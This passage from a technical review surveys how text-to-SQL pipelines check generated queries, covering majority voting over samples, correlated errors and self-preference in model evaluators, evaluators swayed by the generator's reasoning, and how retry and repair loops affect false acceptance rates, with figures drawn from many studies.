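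The results better fit a broader explanation: the evaluator catches mostly crude errors, and it does not matter what removed them. As a rough test, assume that the evaluator catches one fixed share of the wrong queries with a filter that matches nothing, and another fixed share of all other wrong queries. The figures for DIN-SQL and MAC-SQL then imply that the first share is about 91% and the second about 1%. With these shares, the evaluator should have caught about 68 errors from the basic prompt and 51 from CHESS, but it caught 59 and 77.

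This is only suggestive, because Gong and colleagues do not report which queries each check caught. The same shares also fit Spider poorly. If they held there, the evaluator would have caught about 10 of MAC-SQL's errors, but it caught 24.

Faulty reference queries could also account for some of the difference between systems, but labelling 150 of each system's correct queries as wrong would not be enough to explain the gap. Those queries would make up 18% of DIN-SQL's supposed errors and 25% of MAC-SQL's, because MAC-SQL makes fewer mistakes. Even if the evaluator accepted all 150, excluding them would raise its detection rate only to 52% for DIN-SQL and 10% for MAC-SQL.

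## Voting among candidate queries

A normal-looking result is weak evidence that a single query is right. A system with several candidate queries for the same question can also compare their results. Self-consistency counts each candidate as a vote for the result it returns, and the evaluator often then judges a query that returned the winning result.

### How the vote works

Kakkar, Dhir and colleagues (2026), in *RETOOLSQL*, use a typical version:

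1. Sample 16 queries from one model, at a temperature (the setting that controls randomness) high enough to make them differ.
2. Run each query on the database.
3. Discard the queries that fail or return nothing.
4. Group the remaining queries by result.
5. Return a query from the largest group.

The system groups queries by result because many correct SQL queries can answer the same question. For example, `SELECT DISTINCT department_id FROM employees` and `SELECT department_id FROM employees GROUP BY department_id` return the same list, but a vote on the query text would count them as different answers.

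Borchmann and Wydmuch (2025), in *Query and Conquer*, use a softer rule that gives partial credit for similar results. It chooses the query *h* with the highest total similarity to all the sampled queries *h′*:

```text
score(h) = Σ U(h, h′)
```

*U* is the number of cells that two results share, divided by the number of cells in the larger result. If the larger result has five cells and the other matches two of them, *U* is 0.4. If *U* is instead defined as 1 for identical results and 0 otherwise, the rule becomes an ordinary vote.

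### The case for voting

The argument for voting is that correct queries all return the same result, while wrong queries return many different ones. The correct result can therefore win without a majority. If 5 of 16 sampled queries are correct and the other 11 all return different results, the correct result gets five votes and each wrong result gets one.

Both studies measured the gain on BIRD questions. Borchmann and Wydmuch took 30 samples from each model and applied their similarity rule, while Kakkar and colleagues took 16 and used the ordinary vote. Kakkar and colleagues had also trained their two models, versions of Google's Gemma 4, to query the database and check their work before answering.

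| Study | Model | Accuracy, one query | Accuracy, after voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borchmann and Wydmuch | Llama 3.2 3B | 18.6% | 34.8% |
| | Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B | 44.1% | 54.8% |
| | GPT-4o mini | 46.9% | 51.6% |
| | GPT-4o | 51.6% | 52.9% |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60.6% | 62.1% |
| Kakkar and colleagues | Gemma 4 E4B | 68.5% | 70.7% |
| | Gemma 4 31B | 74.3% | 74.8% |

Voting helps weak models most, partly because they write more queries that fail to run, and any vote filters those out. But Borchmann and Wydmuch found that most of the improvements came from replacing a query that ran but was wrong, so voting also removes some semantic errors.

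Voting reduces some kinds of error more than others. For DeepSeek Coder 33B, it reduced confusions about tables and columns by 40%, and wrong joins and wrong output columns by 20%. Logic errors, which include missing and wrong filters, fell by only 11%.

### When the samples share a mistake

Voting fails when the model tends to misread a question in the same way each time. If each of five independent samples has probability *p* of sharing one wrong reading, the chance that at least three of them do is

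```text
P = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵
```

Voting reinforces whichever answer the model already tends to give, right or wrong, and more samples strengthen the effect. If each of five independent samples is wrong with probability *p* = 0.7, the majority is wrong 84% of the time, which is worse than a single sample. At *p* = 0.3, this falls to 16%. With 15 samples, the two figures become 95% and 5%.

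The effect on a whole test therefore depends on how *p* varies between questions. Suppose a model gets 66% of its single queries right, and its wrong queries for any one question all return the same result. If it had a 66% chance on every question, a vote of five would raise its accuracy to 78%. If it instead had a 90% chance on 70 questions out of 100 and a 10% chance on the other 30, its single queries would still be right 66% of the time, but voting would raise that only to about 70%, because the vote would almost always choose a wrong query on the 30 hard questions.

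Strong models seem to repeat the same mistake across samples. Gemma 4 31B produced an average of only 3.4 different query texts per 16 samples, compared with 6.3 for the smaller Gemma. Kakkar and colleagues report that when the larger model could not solve a question, most of its samples clustered on a single wrong query. This undercuts their argument for voting, which is that wrong queries scatter.

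The best model wrote at least one correct query in 16 samples on 81.9% of the 1,534 questions, but the vote chose a correct query on only 74.8%. On about 110 questions, the model wrote a correct query but the vote chose a wrong one. The model wrote no correct query on about 277 others. Some of those 277 probably have faulty reference queries, which are common in BIRD.

*SIRIUS-SQL* found similar losses with two other generators. Majority voting chose a wrong query on 122 questions for one and 100 for the other, even though the candidates included a correct one. Doubling the samples from 8 to 16 added a correct query to the pool for only 27 or 28 more questions per generator, because most new samples repeated earlier ones.

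### Right answers that are empty

Dropping empty results can overturn a correct majority. Suppose a user asks which customers of a branch have missed a payment, and none have. Twelve of 16 sampled queries correctly return no rows. The other four omit the branch filter and return six customers from other branches. The system discards the twelve empty results, so the four wrong queries win the vote and the user receives six plausible names.

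There is still a good reason for the rule. One wrong query may misspell a name, another may use the wrong code and a third may join the wrong columns, but all three return the same empty result and would be counted as agreeing.

The rule also fails to exclude counts of zero from the vote. Several versions of the Jesenik query with different faulty filters would all return 0 and could outvote the correct 26.

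Training can add to the bias against empty answers. Kakkar and colleagues gave their model a small reward for any query that returned at least one value. Zhu and Choi rewrote training questions whose answer was empty, because a model could otherwise earn full marks on them with a trivial query such as `SELECT 1 WHERE False`. As a result, their model was never trained on a question whose correct answer was empty.

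*LLM-Based SQL Generation* tries to repair a query that returns nothing, but keeps it in the final vote if the repaired versions also return nothing. This protects correct queries whose answer is empty, but queries with unrelated mistakes may also return nothing and be counted as agreeing.

### What the winning mistakes look like

Zhu and Choi examined the errors that survive voting in a very strong model, their trained version of Kimi K2.6. They tested it on two corrected versions of the same 498 BIRD questions. One has corrected questions, hints and reference queries, while the other has only corrected reference queries and keeps the original, often unclear, wording.

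For each question on which the voted answer disagreed with the reference, the researchers took the model's most frequent wrong query. This gave 64 cases from 43 questions, because some questions failed in both versions. Two of them then sorted the cases by cause.

| Cause | Cases |
|---|---|
| **Ambiguous question** | **44 (69%)** |
| Unclear what the output should look like | 20 |
| Unclear what to count or filter | 15 |
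| Unclear which column or value the question means | 9 |
| **Real defect in the query** | **20 (31%)** |
| Missed a fact about the schema or the data | 12 |
| Wrong join, output or aggregate | 5 |
| Ignored a hint | 3 |

In the ambiguous cases, the model's query followed a defensible reading of the question that differed from the reference. For example, one question was about "Fresno schools". Fresno is both a city and a county in California, and the reference query filtered by county while the model's query filtered by city. Another question was about "single-bonded molecules", which could mean molecules with at least one single bond or molecules with only single bonds.

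Most of the real defects were missing constraints. One query listed schools with a combined enrolment above 500 but did not exclude rows that were not schools. Another calculated an average price per item by dividing the sum of the prices by the number of items, although the table already stored prices per unit. Such queries run and return believable data, and here they were also the model's most common wrong answers.

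The split depends on judgement, and Zhu and Choi were classifying their own model's errors. A stricter reader might call some of the "defensible" readings mistakes. But even if the split is only roughly right, a large majority for one query often reflects the model's bias toward one reading, and the user may have meant the other.

Voting can still help with unclear questions when the model's usual reading is the intended one. With 16 samples, it raised accuracy from 91.4% to 93.0% on the version with the original wording, and from 93.8% to 94.2% on the fully corrected version. Zhu and Choi conclude that voting mainly compensates for ambiguity, but the gains amount to about eight and two questions, so the difference between them is weak evidence for this.

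### Choosing between the largest groups

If the right query is often in the pool but loses the vote, a system can look more closely at the leading candidates. *CSC-SQL* (Sheng and Xu, 2025) takes one query from each of the two largest groups and gives both, with their results, to a second model, which writes eight new queries. A second vote chooses among these. If the leading candidates already agree, the system skips this step.

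On BIRD's development set, the method was 0.7 to 5.5 percentage points more accurate than plain voting. The largest gain was with a 3-billion-parameter model and 64 samples, where accuracy rose from 58.9% to 64.4%. With a 32-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 69.0% to 71.3%.

The second model needs training for this task. In one test with 16 samples from a 7B generator, plain voting reached 63.7%. Revision by an untrained model of the same size lowered accuracy to 62.3%, while revision by a trained one raised it to 66.8%. The trained model did worse when it saw only the leading query (62.8%) or the top three (64.0%) instead of two. The contrast between two rival queries may help it find the mistake, but Sheng and Xu had also trained it on pairs, which would favour that format.

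The gains were smaller on Spider, where Sheng and Xu used the same revision model without further training. The method gained at most 2.2 points over plain voting there and once did slightly worse. They also warn that it may add little when the generator's samples mostly agree. If every sample shares the same misreading, the second model has no competing query to compare.

*DCMM-SQL* (Xie, Ye and colleagues, 2025) also addresses the problem that a model may favour one incorrect answer. It fine-tunes several generators on different data so that the generators make different mistakes. The system groups the candidate queries by result and takes one query from each group. A trained selector then picks among them as in a multiple-choice question, so it can choose a result that only a few candidates returned.

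The full system scored 72.7% on BIRD's development set, compared with 69.6% for a single generator without the selector. Because the baseline was one generator and not a vote among candidate queries, the 3.1-point gain includes the effects of both the additional generators and the selector.

### Voting across different models

Another way to get more varied candidates is to draw them from different models. Borchmann and Wydmuch tested this with a fixed total of 30 samples and gave every model equal weight.

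| Models in the vote | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Codestral 22B | 52.8% |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 50.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B | 54.8% |
| All three | 55.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | 57.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 62.1% |
| All three | 62.6% |

The two mixtures beat their best member models by only 1.1 and 0.5 points. With ten samples, the second mixture produced at least one correct query on 74.6% of the questions, compared with 70.9% for Gemini alone, but voting selected a correct query slightly less often, at 61.3% against 61.9%.

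*LLM-Based SQL Generation* cites a larger gain from an earlier system, PET-SQL, on Spider, where voting across models added up to 6.9 points, compared with about 0.8 for self-consistency. PET-SQL generated its queries with several models at low temperature, so their variety came from differences between the models rather than from randomness.

Models can also have unequal votes. In the weighted vote of *LLM-Based SQL Generation*, every model starts with a weight of 1, and the query with the highest total weight wins. Whenever a model is wrong, the system multiplies its weight by 1 − ε, where ε is a small number. A randomised version picks one model at a time, with a probability proportional to its weight. Over *T* questions with *N* models, its expected number of mistakes is at most

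```text
mistakes of the best model + 2√(T ln N)
```

For five models and 1,000 questions, that is about 80 more mistakes than the best model makes. The guarantee limits how far the system can fall behind the best model, but does not ensure that the system will do better than that model.

It also assumes that the system learns after each question which models were right. When there are no reference queries, *LLM-Based SQL Generation* adjusts each model's weight by whether its query ran. A model that writes runnable queries with the wrong meaning would then keep its full weight.

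*SIRIUS-SQL* counts independent support more directly. When its other signals tie, it compares how many different combinations of generator and prompt produced a query with the same structure. Ten such queries from one source count once, while queries from three sources count three times. This stops one generator from winning by repetition, but it cannot detect a mistake that all the sources share. An ambiguous question or an undocumented unit can mislead several models in the same way, and may mislead the evaluator too.

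Consensus also left errors in a working telecom system audited by Haowei Liu, Wu and Fang. About 9% of the queries accepted after a stage of consensus and debate among models were still estimated to be wrong, even though the system's queries all run on a single table and need no joins.

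## Evaluators that share the generator's model or context

In many pipelines, the evaluator is the same language model as the generator, given a different prompt, and it may also read the generator's reasoning. Three effects can then lead it to accept a wrong query, and demonstrating each one requires a different kind of experiment.

| Effect | In the Jesenik example | What the experiment changes | What it holds fixed |
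|---|---|---|---|
| Shared error | The evaluator would have written the same wrong join | How alike the evaluator's and generator's mistakes are | The queries and the evaluator's general skill |
| Self-preference | The query reads like the evaluator's own work | Who wrote the query | The evaluator, the question and the mistake |
| Shared context | The generator's explanation makes the join sound right | Whether the evaluator sees the explanation | The evaluator, the question and the query |

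The two problems need different remedies. Hiding the generator's explanation does not correct an error that the generator and evaluator share, and a persuasive explanation can still mislead a different evaluator model.

### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that are both wrong choose the same wrong answer. Among 71 models on one multiple-choice leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company agreed 2 to 7 percentage points more often. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

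The effect on an evaluator is easiest to calculate if it answers the question itself and accepts only answers that match its own. Then

```text
FAR = P(evaluator also wrong | generator wrong) × P(same wrong answer | both wrong)
```

Suppose the evaluator is wrong on 60% of the questions that the generator gets wrong. If their wrong answers match 60% of the time, the FAR is 36%. If they match a third of the time, it is 20%. SQL queries aren't chosen from a short list of options, so chance matches should be rarer, but models can still choose the same plausible but wrong column or misread an ambiguous word in the same way.

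*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) tested evaluators that had no reference answer. Nine models marked the answers that 39 models gave to 8,707 hard exam questions. The study measured how similar each evaluator was to each model it marked by comparing their choices on a multiple-choice version of the questions. The similarity score works much like Cohen's kappa, counting only agreement beyond what two unrelated models with the same accuracies would reach.

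Evaluators gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for the marked model's accuracy (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). For example, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of the answers from its small relative Qwen2.5 7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama was more accurate than Qwen2.5 7B on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). Goel and colleagues caution that they have not shown that similarity causes the higher marks. Their design also does not separate shared errors from a preference for a familiar style.

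In the newest study, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each picked the better of two responses in 400 test pairs. They were right 91% to 93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. Choosing a different provider helped little, since across all six leading models tested, the correlation was 0.42 between providers and 0.40 within Google's Gemini family. It was only 0.07 between a leading model and a small open one.

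Wrong labels could produce much of this pattern. If 4% of the pairs had the wrong label and each leading model erred independently on 4% of all pairs, each model would appear about 92% accurate. Their apparent errors would have a correlation of about 0.46, because both models would nearly always be marked wrong on the mislabelled pairs. Under the same assumption, the correlation between a leading model and a small model that is right two times in three would be about 0.1. Hossain and colleagues found that random label errors barely changed the correlation among their ten weaker judges, but a few bad labels matter much more for judges that rarely err. The many faulty reference queries in text-to-SQL benchmarks would exaggerate shared error in the same way.

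Shared errors can also have causes other than shared training. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and a different kind of automatic grader, and lists unstated task conventions as one possible cause. Undocumented units and company conventions could likewise cause shared errors in text-to-SQL.

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had 21 models judge solutions to logic, mathematics and knowledge problems from themselves, from their own model family and from other families. Models that were better at solving the problems accepted a larger share of the wrong solutions from themselves and their family than weaker models did, but a slightly smaller share of those from other families.

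This result is consistent with shared error, but as a model improves, its remaining mistakes probably also become harder to spot, while the other families' mistakes stay the same. Lu and colleagues suggest another reason self-checks add little for recent models. Signs of self-checking already appeared in 96% of solutions from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek models, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

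### Self-preference

Researchers running benchmarks had already noticed that models rate their own output highly. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) proposed that models favour their own text because they recognise it. The researchers had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 each compare its own summaries of news articles with summaries by people and by the other models. All three favoured their own summaries, and GPT-4 could pick out its own 73.5% of the time.

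The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. With 500 training examples, both exceeded 90% accuracy, and the better a model recognised its summaries, the more it preferred them. When the researchers swapped the model names attached to the summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary carried their own name on one of two collections of articles, but the labels made no clear difference on the other.

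Summaries have no single right answer, so a model that prefers its own may have written the better one. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, therefore used mathematics, factual questions and Python programs, where answers can be checked. When strong models chose their own answers, they were usually right to do so. In mathematics, when exactly one of the two answers was right and Qwen2.5 72B chose its own, it was correct 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. Longer reasoning before the verdict reduced this tendency.

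That 86% still mixes self-preference with shared error. A model that cannot solve a problem may choose a wrong answer no matter who wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated the two by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question:

```text
self-preference = P(judge votes for its own wrong answer)
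                − P(judge votes for another model's wrong answer)
```

Across 37,448 comparisons, about 90% of the apparent self-preference disappeared. In the Python test, which was the closest to SQL, 11 judges chose their own faulty program over a correct one with an average probability of 33%. That was only about four percentage points higher than for another model's faulty program. The largest gap was ten points, for Qwen2.5 72B.

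When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the news-summary experiment, the effect reversed. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were 18 to 23 points less likely to vote for their own inferior summaries than for other models' inferior summaries. This result depends on GPT-5's judgment of which summaries were inferior. On factual multiple-choice questions, however, 7 of the 11 judges still favoured their own wrong answers, by up to 23 points for Llama 3.3 70B.

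The researchers also ran a stricter version, using only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. This version comes closest to changing only the author. The results were similar but less precise, and they suggest that most of what earlier studies called self-preference was judges failing to recognise a wrong answer.

Newer models may still have the bias. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (November 2026) found that every judge ranked its own medical answers higher than outside judges did, with two GPT models showing the largest gap. The size of the effect depended on how the researchers measured it. This comparison also does not control for the mistake itself, because a judge that has learned a wrong medical fact will rank any answer containing it too highly, including its own.

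Most of these experiments ask a judge to choose between two answers, whereas a pipeline's evaluator usually sees one query. Panickssery and colleagues found that models recognised their own summaries less well when they saw only one at a time. SQL also allows less stylistic variation than a news summary, so self-preference is probably a small part of the problem in query pipelines.

### Models that judge their own SQL

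In *Vibe Coding on Trial*, Ullah and Serwadda (2026) had six open models judge their own and one another's SQL for 82 questions about an online shop. CodeLlama 34B had a J of about 0 on its own queries, while the strongest models, such as gpt-oss-120b, judged theirs well. Ullah and Serwadda conclude that self-review can suit a strong generator but not a weak one.

gpt-oss-120b judged CodeLlama's queries with a J above 0.8, so the mistakes in them were not especially hard to find. But gpt-oss-120b is a better evaluator in general, so the comparison does not show that CodeLlama failed because the queries were its own. CodeGemma 7B had a J near or below 0 on almost every model's queries, which shows that an evaluator can fail this badly even when judging other models' work.

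The good results for strong models are based on very few wrong queries, because those models answered almost all 82 questions correctly. If a model wrote four wrong queries, for example, changing the verdict on one of them would change its J by 0.25.

*What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?* also compares a model's verdicts on its own SQL with those of other models. On GPT-4o-mini's queries, GPT-4o ranked a right query above a wrong one 77% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 78%, and GPT-4o-mini itself 72%. The two stronger models did about equally well, although only GPT-4o shares a provider with the generator. This suggests that skill mattered more than the provider, but the test did not include another model as weak as GPT-4o-mini.

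The scores from GPT-4o and Claude had a correlation of 0.43, which the paper presents as a sign that they make different errors. That figure is not comparable with the error correlations that Hossain and colleagues reported, because it describes scores on all queries and because the two models produced their scores in different ways.

Gong and colleagues' low detection rates do not show self-preference either, because no other model judged the same queries for comparison.

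A fairer test would use two models, A and B, that each write queries and judge both sets. With FAR(A on B) as the share of B's wrong queries that A accepts,

```text
own-model effect = ½ × [FAR(A on A) + FAR(B on B) − FAR(A on B) − FAR(B on A)]
```

If A is generally lenient, that raises one added term and one subtracted term, so the leniency cancels out. The same happens if B's mistakes are unusually hard to spot. The remainder combines shared error and self-preference. To isolate self-preference, researchers could keep only the questions where A and B made the same mistake in differently written queries. Ullah and Serwadda's design allows the first calculation, but their strong models made too few mistakes for a reliable result.

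### When the evaluator reads the generator's reasoning

The clearest evidence of persuasion comes from tasks that combine text with images or other media. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), 14 models judged the same answers with and without an explanation. A plausible explanation raised the FAR, the share of wrong answers they accepted, by about 13 percentage points. Explanations written to persuade worked no better than plain ones.

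A judge accepted 36% to 39% of the answers it had earlier called "definitely incorrect" once they came with a plausible explanation. An empty explanation in the same format led it to accept only 10% of them, so most of the effect came from the explanation's content.

A generator's own reasoning can have the same effect. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B accepted 57.8% of the answers to a set of factual questions, although only 23.2% were right. Its FAR was therefore at least 45%, even if it accepted every right answer. When it also saw the generator's reasoning, it accepted still more. The paper suggests that weak judges are misled because reasoning can stay coherent after an early mistake. In the Jesenik example, a generator might wrongly state that account numbers identify clients and then explain every later step correctly.

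These experiments did not use SQL, and the second finding concerns weak judges. A strong evaluator that can read the query may be harder to mislead, but none of these studies measured that.

### Whether a fresh instance removes the bias

Alrashed and colleagues say that using a fresh instance as the evaluator breaks the "confirmation bias" that makes a model overlook flaws in its own reasoning. Their experiments do not test this claim, because none of their evaluators saw the generator's context. They do show that a fresh instance is not enough, since direct critique still accepted most of the wrong queries. A fresh instance of the same model has the same training, so it can repeat the generator's misreading without seeing its reasoning.

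*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) compared a model's reviews of its own work in the original session with its reviews in a new session that contained only the finished text, though not for SQL. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 programs, documents and presentation scripts, and Song added five errors to each before the model reviewed them.

| Review | Share of errors found | Share of objections that were valid |
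|---|---|---|
| New session, finished text only | 27.1% | 31.5% |
| Original session, one review | 28.3% | 26.2% |
| New session, with the original instructions | 21.8% | 27.4% |
| Original session, second review | 22.7% | 21.0% |

A review in a new session clearly beat a second review in the original session, but it did not clearly beat a single review there. An earlier version of the paper also reported an advantage over the single review, but Song withdrew that conclusion after excluding a run whose records were not enough to confirm that the findings were the model's unedited output.

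The design may also understate the benefit of a new session. Song added the errors afterwards, so the original conversation presumably contained no reasoning that supported them. But when a generator misreads a question, it may leave reasoning in the conversation that supports its mistake.

Song also cites an experiment by Tsui (2026) that held the error fixed and changed only where it appeared. Fourteen open models often failed to correct an error in their own output but corrected the same error when it came from outside. This "blind spot" averaged 64.5%. None of these models was trained in extended reasoning, so the figure may not apply to current evaluators.

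Researchers could test Alrashed and colleagues' claim for SQL by having the generator's model and an equally skilled different model evaluate the same queries, each with and without the generator's reasoning. If hiding the reasoning lowers the false acceptance rate for both models, the reasoning is persuading both to accept wrong queries. If hiding it helps the generator's model much more, that model is especially prone to being persuaded by its own reasoning.

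The test would also need a version with unrelated text of the same length, because extra context can by itself change an evaluator's strictness, as Mazaheri and Mazaheri found with earlier audits. It should also report the FRR, because the generator may have looked up facts, such as the meaning of `status = 2`, and an evaluator without them might reject more correct queries.

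## How a wrong approval spreads through retries and handovers

In many pipelines, when the evaluator rejects a query, the generator writes another, until the evaluator accepts one or the system reaches a limit. Each retry gives a lenient evaluator another chance to accept a wrong query. Its approval then goes to agents and users who never saw the check.

### Regenerating until the evaluator accepts

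Take the direct critique in Alrashed and colleagues' experiment, with a FAR of 0.775 and an FRR of 0.062, and allow up to three attempts per question. Suppose that the generator is completely consistent, so that it always answers some questions correctly and always gets the others wrong. Suppose also that the evaluator judges each attempt independently. A question then goes unanswered only if the evaluator rejects all *k* attempts, so

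```text
FAR after k looks = 1 − (1 − FAR)^k
FRR after k looks = FRR^k
```

On a question that the generator always gets wrong, the chance of three rejections in a row is 0.225³, or 1.1%. The other 98.9% of the time, the evaluator accepts a wrong query.

The next table assumes that the generator always answers 73% of questions correctly and always gets the other 27% wrong.

| Looks allowed | Questions answered | Wrong answers per 100 questions | Right among accepted |
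|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.4% | 20.9 | 76.6% |
| 2 | 98.4% | 25.6 | 73.9% |
| 3 | 99.7% | 26.7 | 73.2% |

Without an evaluator, 73% of the answers would be right. After three checks, the evaluator barely improves on that figure, because nearly all the queries it first rejected, right or wrong, have been approved on a retry.

Retries also lower precision with a better evaluator. At the rates Claude Opus 5.5 had when it saw the SQL and results (a FAR of 26.0% and an FRR of 24.2%), precision would fall from 89% after one look to 82% after three, while the share of questions answered would rise from 62% to 88%. Retrying a consistent generator has much the same effect as making the evaluator more lenient.

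The 98.9% is a worst case, because it assumes that the evaluator's verdicts on the same mistake are independent. If the evaluator always gave the same verdict on the same mistake, retries would change nothing and the figure would stay at 77.5%. Real evaluators fall in between. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports the verdicts of eight language-model judges on 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems. The judges accepted about half of these answers on average, and a third of the answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Another check adds little chance of catching a mistake that almost every judge accepts.

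### When each attempt is a fresh draw

Retries work better if the generator has a real chance of success each time. Suppose that every attempt is right with probability *p*, independently of earlier attempts. Let *a* be the chance that an attempt is both right and accepted, and *s* the chance that it is accepted at all. Iyengar shows that after up to *N* attempts

```text
P(the system returns a right answer) = (a / s) × [1 − (1 − s)^N]
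```

The first factor, *a*/*s*, is the precision of accepted queries, and it does not depend on *N*. The second factor, the chance that the evaluator accepts a query at all, grows with more attempts. If *p* were 0.73 on every question, three attempts would raise the number of right answers per 100 questions from 68 to 77, but precision would stay at 76.6% however often the system retried.

Most generators probably lie between these two cases. Suppose one has a 90% chance of answering correctly on about 79 questions out of 100 and a 10% chance on the other 21, which still averages 73%. After three looks, precision falls to 74.8%, and 88% of the accepted answers to the 21 hard questions are wrong.

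Iyengar gives an example of how much questions can vary in difficulty. Llama 3 8B solved problems from a mathematics benchmark 27% of the time on average. If all the problems had been equally hard, ten attempts would have produced at least one right answer to 96% of them. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Passing the failures to Gemma 7B would have helped less than one might expect, because that model mostly failed on the same problems.

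These are small, old models working on mathematics. The best clue for text-to-SQL is that Kakkar and colleagues' stronger model tends to repeat one wrong query across its samples. This is closer to the consistent generator than to fresh draws.

### How many attempts are worth making

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured the effect of retries on small programming tasks. Each benchmark's ordinary unit tests served as the evaluator, and a much larger set of tests determined whether a program was correct. A correct program earned one point, a wrong program that passed the ordinary tests lost a fixed number of points, and giving no answer scored zero.

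When accepting a wrong program carried a four-point penalty, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models compared, even though there was no penalty for making more attempts. With a high enough penalty for wrong programs, it was best not to try at all. Wrong programs were accepted more often as the number of attempts grew, because the models solved the easy tasks early, leaving the hard ones for later attempts. The increase was steep for Llama 3.1 70B and gradual for Code Llama, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

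For the consistent generator in the table above, allowing a second look adds 4.2 right answers and 4.7 wrong ones per 100 questions, so it does net harm if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good. The third look adds 0.3 right answers and 1.1 wrong ones. With fresh draws, the second look adds 7.3 right answers and 2.2 wrong ones, so it helps unless a wrong answer does more than about 3.3 times as much harm as a right one does good. Whether to retry or abstain therefore depends on both how the generator fails and how harmful an error is.

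When a team upgrades its generator, the evaluator's FAR may rise even as more of the accepted answers are right, so the team needs to measure the evaluator again. Stroebl and colleagues found that programs that passed the ordinary tests were more often wrong if they came from a weak model. If those programs are right less often than a strong model's first attempts, the weak model cannot catch up by retrying. Iyengar reports that about 31% of GPT-4o's wrong programs passed the ordinary tests on one benchmark, compared with 1.5% for the much weaker Vicuna 7B. The two findings are compatible because GPT-4o's mistakes are harder to catch, but it makes far fewer of them.

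More encouragingly, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025), in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, kept improving Gemini 1.5 Pro's reasoning by sampling more responses and having the same model verify them, until it outperformed OpenAI's o1-preview. Their method picks the best of many responses instead of stopping at the first acceptable one. In contrast, *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* found that, for two 7-billion-parameter models, search guided by a verifier beat plain repeated sampling when there were few samples but did worse as the number grew, partly because the verifiers ranked candidates wrongly. None of these experiments used SQL.

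### Repairs that break right queries

Many loops ask a model to repair the rejected query instead of starting again. A repair can use the evaluator's reasons, which the arithmetic above does not include, but it can also break a correct query.

Gong and colleagues counted both effects on BIRD. In one test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet debugged every query without being told whether or where it was wrong. In the other, the researchers' system, SQLens, checked the queries for errors and gave the model its reports one problem at a time.

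| Queries from | Debugging alone: fixed | Debugging alone: broken | SQLens: fixed | SQLens: broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 22 | 21 | 66 | 16 |
| MAC-SQL | 39 | 27 | 78 | 18 |
| CHESS | 23 | 11 | 40 | 12 |
| DIN-SQL | 233 | 24 | 303 | 20 |

With the basic prompt, debugging changed the correctness of 43 queries for a net gain of one. It fixed 3.7% of the wrong queries and broke 2.5% of the right ones. Repair helps only if

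```text
(1 − p) × share of wrong queries fixed  >  p × share of right queries broken
```

where *p* is the share of queries that were right to begin with. At those rates, the two sides balance when *p* is about 60%, almost exactly the basic prompt's accuracy. A generator that is right 73% of the time would lose a little under one right query per 100. Better generators leave less to fix and more to break, so a repair step that once helped can become harmful after an upgrade. Faulty reference queries blur these counts, since a repair that answers the question properly may count as a break.

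SQLens ends with another evaluator, the SQL Auditor, which compares the original query with the repaired one and keeps the version that fits the question better. Across the four systems, the auditor prevented 8 breaks but undid 11 fixes, so it barely changed the total number of correct queries. It did make SQLens more cautious, which may suit a team that wants to avoid breaking queries that already work.

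Queries that the evaluator correctly rejects often stay wrong after repair. The evaluator's yes-or-no check flagged about 72 of MAC-SQL's queries, and 47 of those were wrong. When Gong and colleagues sent all the flagged queries for repair, the model fixed 10 and broke 3. About 37 of the wrong queries remained wrong, and in a retry loop the evaluator could approve any of them on a later check.

More rounds of criticism don't reliably help either. In *BAPPA* (Ahmed, Ahasan and colleagues, 2025), three agents read one another's queries and revised their own over three rounds, and a judge merged the results into one query after each round. The table shows accuracy on 500 BIRD questions.

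| Model | No discussion | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 33.2% | 35.8% | 38.2% | 37.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48.8% | 48.4% | 47.8% | 47.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52.4% | 53.0% | 51.6% | 52.6% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 22.2% | 5.8% | 6.0% | 3.4% |

Qwen2.5 7B gained the most, up to 10.6 points. The changes for the two larger Gemma models amount to a handful of questions and could be noise. CodeLlama's drop is too large to be noise, so the discussion must have turned most of its right answers into wrong ones.

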